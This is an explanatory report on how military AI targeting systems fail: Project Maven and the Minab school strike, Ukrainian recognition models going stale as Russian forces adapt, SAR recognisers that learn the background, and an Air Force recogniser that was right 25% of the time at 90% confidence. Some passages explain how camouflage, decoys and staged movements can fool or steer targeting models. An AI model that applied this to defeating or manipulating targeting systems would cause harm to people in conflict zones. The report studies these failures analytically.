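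Faster software can also leave commanders more time for checking, if they use it that way. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes (an invented figure) to compare a site with a recent satellite image and a public map. Checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or about four working days for eight people. This estimate suggests that a command preparing a war could have done a basic check of every fixed site.

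### Human error, overreliance on AI, or both

In nearly all the published accounts, people rather than software created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The accounts differ on what Maven contributed afterwards.

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to the New York Times that month also thought AI was an unlikely cause and suspected human error, although investigators were still examining whether any AI model had contributed.

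Months later, investigators told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was also among the failures. Officials said that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this remains unclear. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that what users think such tools do often differs from what the contract specifies.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir was responsible neither for the data in Maven nor for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. The two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data it feeds into Maven.

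Palantir's denial and the investigators' finding can both be true. The software may have met the contract's requirements while its users relied on a check that it didn't perform. This seems to have been an unusual form of automation bias, in which the absence of a warning reassured some staff. If Maven had not been checking a record, the absence of a warning was no evidence that the record was accurate. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake with missing IFF replies.

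CNN's account complicates this explanation. If the database was already flagging old intelligence and commanders overrode the alerts, the problem was not simply that everyone was waiting for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be accurate if different people were involved, or if the alerts did not carry over into Maven. Investigators could tell these possibilities apart by finding out who saw an alert for this site and whether anyone skipped a check because they thought Maven had already made it.

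Bloomberg does not conclude that AI chose the school on its own, as 24ur and The New Indian Express point out. Whether Maven mattered in a broader sense depends on what the planners would have done without it. They might have struck fewer sites on the first day and had longer to examine each one, or they might have worked through the same list with the same wrong entry, roughly as happened in Belgrade.

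The sourcing is weak on both sides. These claims rest on officials or other people whom the reporters do not name:

- An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, and later reviewers did not update the database.
- Commanders set aside alerts about old data.
- Staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.
- No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.
- Human target work, not AI, was the cause.

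Albergotti's sources spoke before the military inquiry had finished, and they partly describe what would normally happen to such a target rather than what they saw happen to this one. Bloomberg's account is stronger because some of its sources were directly involved in the inquiry, but outsiders cannot check it against the report. The physical changes at the school are much better established because anyone can examine the commercial satellite images. Amnesty International examined them and dated the wall to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone.

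Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, is one of the few critics who speak on the record. He told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He had separately warned Albergotti that staff could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

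### New checks in Maven and an unreleased report

After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it can recheck the intelligence behind a target. The new functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The change brings the software closer to what some staff had already expected of it, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can add a function that its contract never required.

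Whether the new check would have caught the error at Minab depends on the information it can access. The target database alone would show an old but consistent entry, so the check would also need the 2019 remarks, recent images or public sources to detect a contradiction. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having people review any anomalies. A list of 1,000 targets would be easy to compare, though maps contain errors too, and an enemy could label a military building as a school. Neither NDTV nor The New Indian Express gives any test results for Palantir's new functions.

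The Pentagon has been slow to release the inquiry's findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told Fox News the next day that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

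In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay publication until at least after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had not released its findings, and no news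 outlet appears to have reported a release by 4 December.

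## Ukraine: models trained on an enemy who has changed his methods

The target entry for Minab went out of date when part of a naval base became a school, without anyone trying to mislead American planners. An enemy in the field, however, changes his methods on purpose. Once one side's software can recognise a vehicle or a habit, the other side has a reason to change it, so a model that works well may make its own training data go out of date sooner.

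Ukraine's first models went stale when Russian forces changed how they moved. In 2022 a group of volunteers called Avengers, now part of the defence ministry, trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from cameras along main roads. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews, reports that the models became less useful after Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely on the roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear from varying angles and at varying sizes and resolutions.

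### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let x be what a sensor records and y the correct label. The training data then follows a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in how often each kind of observation turns up, p(x), while the chance of each label given the observation, p(y|x), stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The move from roadside cameras to drones was largely a shift of this kind, because a truck should still be labelled a truck when it is seen from above.

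A covariate shift changes the inputs a model sees but not the right answers for them. It still causes errors, because the model only approximates p(y|x) and does so badly where it had few training examples. A change in the weather can be enough to cause such errors. Maven's accuracy falls from about 60% to below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts scored 84% overall.

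In concept drift, the probability of an outcome given the same inputs, p(y|x), changes. Suppose a model estimates the chance of an attack when small groups of vehicles drive to a tree line after dark. Last year 5% of these movements preceded an attack, and the rest delivered supplies. The enemy then starts to assemble his assault troops the same way, and the share rises to 60%. The vehicles look the same as before, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would find nothing, but the model's estimate of 5% is now far too low.

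Decoys can cause concept drift in pictures. CSIS reports that both armies frequently use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. If 95 of every 100 tank shapes in the drone footage were real tanks, and the enemy adds 95 convincing inflatables, the chance that a tank shape is a tank drops from 95% to 49%. Retraining on the same kind of picture can teach the model the new percentage but not how to tell a tank from a perfect copy, which takes a closer look or another sensor. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition, yet also says that AI software counters them. These claims could both be true, since some decoys are much better than others.

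### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Ukraine was using mid-range drones, some with AI-assisted targeting, to hit supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look different from the images used to train a classifier. A person can still easily recognise the trucks, but he said the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. The report already mentions a truck with a swirling pattern.

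In terms of the formula, this is covariate shift. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness" and explains that vision models often rely on very specific features to recognise an object.

It is much less certain whether the stripes work. One of the Russian bloggers quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said they would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on thermal cameras. All of this is expert reasoning, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of detection rates for striped and plain trucks.

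The evidence for an older disguise is slightly better. In 2023, images showed Russian bombers with tyres laid on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, but she gave no figures either.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. That protects against some false alarms, since the operator can reject a vehicle that the software has wrongly flagged. It helps less with missed threats, because an operator who oversees several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags may never see a striped truck that the software has missed.

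Retraining can also add false alarms. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The risk is serious on roads that soldiers and civilians share. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles also made false alarms more likely.

### Less than half of targets, or 70%

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. In March 2026 he told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more". He blamed camouflage and thought the technology worked better in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

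The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives a higher figure. It reports that the ministry's software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day or night, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The two figures describe different systems, since Matviyuk was talking about targeting by drones, while the ministry's software analyses video inside DELTA, the battlefield system that collects and shares data across Ukrainian units.

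The ministry's figure and Matviyuk's may also count different things. Suppose an area contains 100 Russian vehicles, human analysts can find 60 of them in the video, and the software finds 42 of those 60. The software has detected 70% of the vehicles that people could find, but only 42% of all the vehicles there. The ministry doesn't explain how it counts targets that nobody saw, and Matviyuk doesn't explain how he arrived at "less than half".

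Hidden vehicles can distort the training data too. If the people labelling the footage miss a vehicle, it gets no label, and the model may learn to treat it as part of the landscape. Vehicles under the best new camouflage are therefore likely to have the fewest labelled examples.

The ministry had already claimed a 70% detection rate at an earlier conference, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers*. The number of streams seems to have doubled since then, from the more than 50,000 a month reported in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The unchanged rate could mean that retraining has kept up with the enemy, or that nobody has measured the rate again.

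Some errors occur even when the enemy hasn't adapted. A drone developer quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* says that trees confuse the algorithms, which also sometimes mistake reflections in puddles for vehicles. Operators have to double-check the automatic target locks.

### Jamming and new drones

Russian jamming in Ukraine exposed an outdated assumption in the design of the Skydio X2, an American reconnaissance drone. Skydio told CSIS that it had built the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where there was little or no jamming. The drone's radio used fixed frequencies, a flaw that new training data could not have repaired, and in 2022 jamming cut its range and broke its communications. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that could resist jamming.

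Jamming also led both sides to put recognition software on the drones themselves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that they turned to machine vision from at least mid-2023, partly so that a drone could keep following a target after losing its operator's signal. At that stage, the drones still relied on people to tell one kind of target from another. Onboard models have to run on small, cheap chips, so Ukrainian companies train small models on small data sets. They can also retrain these models quickly, but each new version then has to reach every drone. The Army had the same problem at Dhahran, where a finished fix did not arrive in time.

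New drone types are a problem for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that the network covers about 20,000 square kilometres and that only 1.6% of its detections are false alarms. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely.

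That week matters because many Ukrainian radars stay off, to avoid Russian attack, until an acoustic alert prompts operators to switch them on. Zvook first separates aerial threats from other sounds and then identifies the type of threat. It still raises an alert if it recognises a new drone as a threat but gets the type wrong, but if it doesn't recognise the threat at all, the radar may stay off while the drone flies past.

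Some new drone types may sound the same as older ones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to 19 June 2025. If this drone had the same engine as earlier Shaheds, it sounded the same, but an operator could steer it. Even with a model that recognised the Shahed perfectly, the crew would have an outdated idea of what it could do.

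### Forecasts from past behaviour

Recognition models become less accurate mostly when things look or sound different. Software that forecasts what an enemy will do is more exposed to concept drift, and Ukraine is about to receive some. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model of Russian movement patterns that Talia Beech first developed to study endangered birds. Engineers are now integrating it into DELTA. Beech says "the science stayed the same", but Russian commanders, unlike birds, might change their movements because somebody has modelled them. NATO's announcement presents the model as a signal to Russian forces that others can monitor and analyse them, which gives them a reason to move differently.

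A second model predicts which types of drone Russia will use on the front line, where and when, from past attacks and the weather. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, reports that developers have tested it on real data and that it is ready to connect to the army's systems. The link with weather should be fairly stable, since wind and fog limit what a given drone can do, but the link with past attacks depends on Russian choices. A test on historical data can show that the model learned earlier attack patterns, but not how quickly it would detect new ones. No public account reports either model failing in this way.

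### From the front line to the training set

Ukraine has an unusually large amount of recent data. The ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA, and staff add new material continuously. War Room (2025) describes a non-profit, OCHI, that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews.

The Avengers team wrote common labelling rules that cover image resolution and season, among other things. It also keeps a validation set of images that don't appear in the training data. For a particular tank, this set includes pictures of it in different colours, camouflaged, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. These pictures test a model much better than more pictures of tanks in open fields would, but the team has to update the set as new disguises appear.

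Outside developers submit their code to the platform, where the models are trained on the footage, and can't copy the data, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. In March 2026, Ukraine announced that it would open the data to allies (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). DroneXL (2026) reports a partnership with Germany in April, and Britain became the first foreign partner on the platform itself that summer. Britain is considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to a defence source quoted in Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

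*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies therefore train their models on data from an earlier stage of the fighting. Neither government has said how long the delay is. A few days would hardly matter, but several months could span several changes of tactics. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that an American company plans to train models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, but footage recorded before a change of tactics contains no examples of the new ones, however many hours there are.

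### How much old data to keep

After a covariate shift, the old examples are still correctly labelled, so a team can keep its pictures of green trucks and add striped ones. Concept drift makes the old examples contradict the new ones, and the team has to decide how much weight to give the old ones.

In the earlier example of vehicles at the tree line, the team has 10,000 old records, 500 of which (5%) preceded an attack. In the latest week it collected 100 more, 60 of which preceded an attack. A rarer and more dangerous threat accounts for one record in 1,000. The table compares three ways of using the data and shows what happens if the enemy notices and stages 100 harmless movements in the same week.

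| Training data | Estimated chance of attack | Examples of the rare threat | Estimate after 100 staged movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, counted equally | 5.5% | About 10 | 5.5% |
| Latest week only | 60% | Probably none | 30% |
| Everything, with old records at 1% weight | 32.5% | About 10, nearly all at 1% weight | 21.7% |

If every record counts equally, the old ones outweigh the new. At 100 new records a week, the estimate would take more than a year and a half to reach even 30%. A model trained only on the latest week gives the right estimate at once, though with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But there is a 90% chance that the week contains no example of the rare threat, so the model would probably not learn to recognize it. This model is also easy to manipulate, because the staged movements halve its estimate but barely affect the model trained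 on all the records. One week of staged movements could achieve the same effect as the hundred harmless swarms used against the destroyer.

The third method is a compromise, and 1% is an arbitrary weight. A better approach would be to discount only the records whose meaning has changed and keep examples of the rare threat at full weight. Identifying the changed records is a job more for intelligence analysts than for programmers. Ukraine's preference for small, specialised models could help, because a team can retrain one without disturbing the rest. Testing each new version on both old and new threats would show whether it had lost the ability to detect any. There seems to be no public evidence on how often Ukrainian models lose this ability, or on whether Russia has tried to steer them.

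### Updates against the pace of change

The only published figure for the overall pace of change comes from C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, which states that drone designs on Ukraine's battlefields "reportedly evolve every six weeks". It doesn't name a source or define what counts as a new design.

| Change or update | Reported time |
|---|---|
| New drone designs | About six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub |
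| Collecting the sound of a new drone type | About one week, according to CSIS |
| Adding data to Avengers Labs | "Continuously", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Releasing data to outside developers | After a delay of unstated length, according to Livingstone |
| Retraining DELTA's image recognition | No published figure |

If a new drone appeared every six weeks and Zvook's team needed one week to respond, the network would be out of date about a sixth of the time. On the monthly cycle that Cruz and colleagues proposed, the new recordings would wait another 15 days on average for the next release, so the network would be out of date for about 22 days out of 42, or roughly half the time. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that work starts as soon as the drone appears. Someone has to notice it first, and a model that mislabels the drone won't help them do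 that.

Sound is probably one of the easier kinds of new data to collect, since every flight of a new drone produces another recording. Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images for striped trucks suggests a longer wait, unless developers add the stripes to existing pictures digitally. Data on a change of tactics may take even longer to collect, since the change shows only over several attacks.

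It would be useful to know a model's detection rate in each week after a new disguise or tactic appears. Ukraine may well have these figures for its own systems, but publishing them would show Russia which disguises work. When RFE/RL asked about the striped trucks, Brave1's spokesman said only that both sides keep adapting and that he had "no comment on the specifics".

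## Image recognition that learned the background instead of the target

New paint can defeat a recogniser that has learned what a truck looks like, but a recogniser can also fail on an unaltered truck because it learned something else about the pictures. The usual illustration is a story about the US Army, in which researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It labels every photograph correctly, including those kept back for testing, but fails on a new set. Someone eventually notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the empty forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

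The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects published versions of the story back to 1992, finds that they disagree about almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were and whether the network relied on cloud, shadow or the way a laboratory developed the film. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment.

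The tank story most likely began with a remark from the audience at a conference. *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously sunny and the one without them cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't claim that anyone tested this explanation.

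The essay suggests that the talk was about work by Kanal and Randall, who published *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* in 1964. Their procedure detected targets in aerial photographs. A report from the same project describes a processing step that removed overall brightness, which would have made it hard to tell the photographs apart by the weather. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

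The essay accepts that biased data is a real problem but argues that the story exaggerates it. Engineers now normalise brightness, vary their training pictures artificially, and start from networks already trained on over a million photographs. The essay also argues that if such failures were common, people would cite real examples instead of a legend. Research on radar images provides a well-documented example of such a failure.

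### How training rewards the wrong cue

Any cue that separates the labels will reduce a model's training errors, whether the cue comes from the object or from how the pictures were collected.

Suppose a team has 1,000 drone pictures, half of tanks and half of trucks. It photographed most of the tanks on a sandy test range and most of the trucks on grass at a depot. A rule based on the vehicle's shape is right only 90% of the time because some vehicles are partly hidden. A rule based on terrain labels everything on sand a tank and everything on grass a truck.

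| Pictures | Tanks on sand | Tanks on grass | Trucks on sand | Trucks on grass | Terrain rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 90% |
| In use, terrain unrelated to vehicle | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 90% |
| In use, terrain reversed | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 90% |

The terrain rule makes 50 errors in training and the shape rule makes 100, so a model that could use only one cue would do better in training with terrain. In the training pictures, sand favours "tank" by 19 to 1, and a tank-like shape favours it by 9 to 1. If the two cues err independently, the odds are 19 to 9 that the terrain rule is right when they conflict. The best model using both cues therefore gives the same labels as the terrain rule and fails just as badly in use.

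Real pictures contain many more than two cues, and a network usually learns some from the object and some from the background. The radar studies try to measure how much the network uses each.

### Ten military vehicles on grass

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at a depression angle (the radar's downward angle) of 17 degrees, then labels images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the vehicles on flat grassland. Modern networks label about 99% of the test images correctly.

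In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) tested whether a network could identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground alone. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

A network that receives only grass has to use it, but one that also receives the vehicle might ignore it, so the grass doesn't necessarily account for 73% of an ordinary network's success. Shaya trained another network on only a central square containing the vehicle, and it scored 98.5%, almost as high as the 99.1% for whole images. Either source is enough for a high score, so the score alone can't show which one a network uses.

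Other experiments, which Shaya summarises, address that more directly by examining networks that had trained on whole images:

- Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle instead left 27%.
- Geng and colleagues replaced the ground in the test images with other ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.
- Heiligers and Huizing mapped which parts of an image most influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate. It relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles.

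The drop Belloni reported is hard to interpret, because the network had never been trained on images with the ground blanked out, and the blank areas may have caused some of the errors. Geng's test avoids blank areas, so it is better evidence that networks use the grass even when the vehicle is in full view.

A model can identify a tank from the grass around it because patches of grass differ in height, density and water content, which all affect the radar echo. This would work if each vehicle stood on its own patch throughout the collection, but the details that might confirm that they did are not public.

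### Dividing the credit between vehicle and grass

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each part of an image contributes to a network's answer. They divided the images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. They then replaced different combinations of these regions with noise and recorded the network's score for the correct vehicle.

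To share out the credit, they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory:

φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of regions, S is any group of them without region i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are intact. The formula gives the average amount that region i raises the score when it is added back, taken over every possible order of adding back the regions.

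Suppose an image has two regions, a vehicle and the ground, and the score is 0 for pure noise, 4 with only the vehicle intact, 3 with only the ground intact and 12 with both. The vehicle adds 4 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, an average of 6.5. The ground adds 3 or 8, an average of 5.5, so it gets 46% of the credit. That share includes half of the 5 points that appear only when both regions are intact, because the method splits them equally, so it doesn't mean that 46% of the correct answers depend on the ground.

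Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks. The rest of the credit goes to the shadow, which carries real information about the vehicle's shape.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ground's share | Vehicle's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 45% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 53% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 41% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 38% | 93.1% |
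| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 33% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39% | 35% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 | 50% | 27% | 98.2% |

The most accurate network also relied most on the ground, so a buyer who compared only test scores would have chosen it. In the four largest networks, the ground contributed more than the vehicle. The exact shares are less certain than they appear in the table, because the vehicle outlines came from computer models that don't always match the radar images.

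The team also tried to remove one of the cues. In MSTAR, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between vehicle types but is similar in each type's training and test images. Li and colleagues measured this ratio in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(vehicle brightness ÷ ground brightness), so a vehicle four times as bright as the ground scores about 12. They randomly rescaled the ground's brightness so that every image scored between 11 and 14 decibels. This reduced the ground's share of the credit, which confirms that brightness had been a cue. But the larger networks still relied heavily on the ground, because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

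### A newer benchmark with several scenes

More varied data should make the background less useful. ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar image dataset, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya repeated the masking experiments on it. He first used training and test images from the same scenes, then trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a factory, an urban area and woodland.

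| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the new scenes, the network's accuracy was eight points higher with the surroundings hidden. The background had become misleading, as in the invented example with terrain.

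But the background explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones with whole images, and still fell by 64 points with the surroundings removed. Some of that remaining drop may come from ground that the mask left in place. The square it kept was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two-thirds of the square was ground or shadow. Some may also be distribution shift, if the vehicles themselves produced different echoes in different places.

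Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X beat the first network, which had started from ordinary photographs, by four to six points on the two benchmarks. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more information from the background. The new scenes slightly support his conclusion, because removing the surroundings there helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and the other network by 8.0.

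These results weaken the tank essay's reassurance. Shaya's networks had the prior training, adjusted contrast and artificially varied pictures that were supposed to prevent this kind of failure, yet the background still predicted the vehicle. But the reassurance also depended on very large and varied data sets, and 40 vehicles in five scenes falls far short of that. Most military data sets also fall short, because pictures of an enemy's missile launchers are much harder to get than pictures of cats.

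Anyone with the images could have caught the problem, and Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognisers were exploiting MSTAR's shared background. Researchers kept using the benchmark, and most still report a single accuracy figure, although Shaya's masking checks take two extra training runs. There seems to be no public case of a fielded weapon failing because of the grass in MSTAR's images, so the known harm is two decades of inflated scores.

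### Right 25% of the time and 90% confident

An experimental US Air Force image recogniser failed on new images in a test that became public in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports that the software first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software was accurate about 25% of the time, but "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which worried him more than the errors.

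A commander who receives 100 identifications at 90% confidence expects about 10 to be wrong, but in this test about 75 would have been. The damage is worse if staff use the confidence figure to decide what to check. A command that sends an analyst only the identifications below 80% confidence would leave most of these errors unchecked.

Testers check a recogniser's calibration by grouping its answers by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. The result holds only for the kind of data they tested. In the invented example of tanks and trucks, the combined model is 99.4% confident when shape and terrain agree (odds of 171 to 1) and 67.9% confident when they conflict (19 to 9). Averaged over all the pictures, that gives:

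| Pictures | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 95% |
| In use, terrain unrelated to vehicle | 84% | 50% |
| In use, terrain reversed | 76% | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on its training images. In use, its confidence drops a little because the cues conflict more often, but its accuracy drops much more.

The way many networks calculate confidence adds to the problem. The network gives each class it knows a score z and converts the scores into percentages:

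Confidence in class k = e^(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first class gets 91%. This percentage compares the known classes only with each other, and there is no class for "unlike anything in training". An unfamiliar picture can therefore get a high percentage if it resembles one class slightly more than the rest. Simpson didn't explain how the Air Force's software calculated its confidence, so this may or may not be what went wrong there.

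Simpson blamed the "wrong training data", which could mean a spurious pattern or distribution shift alone. The public evidence establishes only the shift. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Because a missile looks different from above, a model that had learned only the missile's shape could still have failed.

Shaya's experiments suggest that a new angle alone can lower accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The last figure is close to the Air Force's 25%, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

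Shaya also found that the viewing angle can become a spurious cue. He trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles and on another 10 types at only one of them. When he tested the networks at the angle the 10 types lacked, 45 degrees away, accuracy on those types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of those 10 types to one of the other 30, apparently because they had learned to associate that angle with the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but he recorded only which vehicle the network chose, not its confidence.

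The Air Force could have separated the possible causes by changing the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles one at a time. It could also have masked the missile in the original pictures to see whether the software still reported one. Because the angle of a radar image is always known, Shaya proposes that software compare it with the angles in the training images for each vehicle and refer the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. This check doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

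### Project Maven's detectors, 2017 to 2024

The Pentagon's Project Maven began using image recognition in combat in December 2017, and early reports of its accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. The detectors that went to Somalia that month did much worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find it useful.

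The two figures might not conflict even if they came from the same footage. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. Neither account explains how its figure was calculated.

In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson described the software's first weeks in Somalia. It examined each frame of drone video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They started using it again after the project sent someone to work beside them and adjust the display. Later, during a live operation, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

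*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives the clearest sign that the background mattered. It reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan later dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have learned to look for dark figures on pale ground, which would be a spurious pattern, or people may be harder to see against jungle. Scores for human analysts on the same footage would help to distinguish these explanations, because a spurious pattern would lower the software's scores much more than the analysts'.

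Maven's models had similar trouble in Ukraine in early 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says they were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Retraining works for stale or missing data, provided that there are plenty of new examples of enemy targets.

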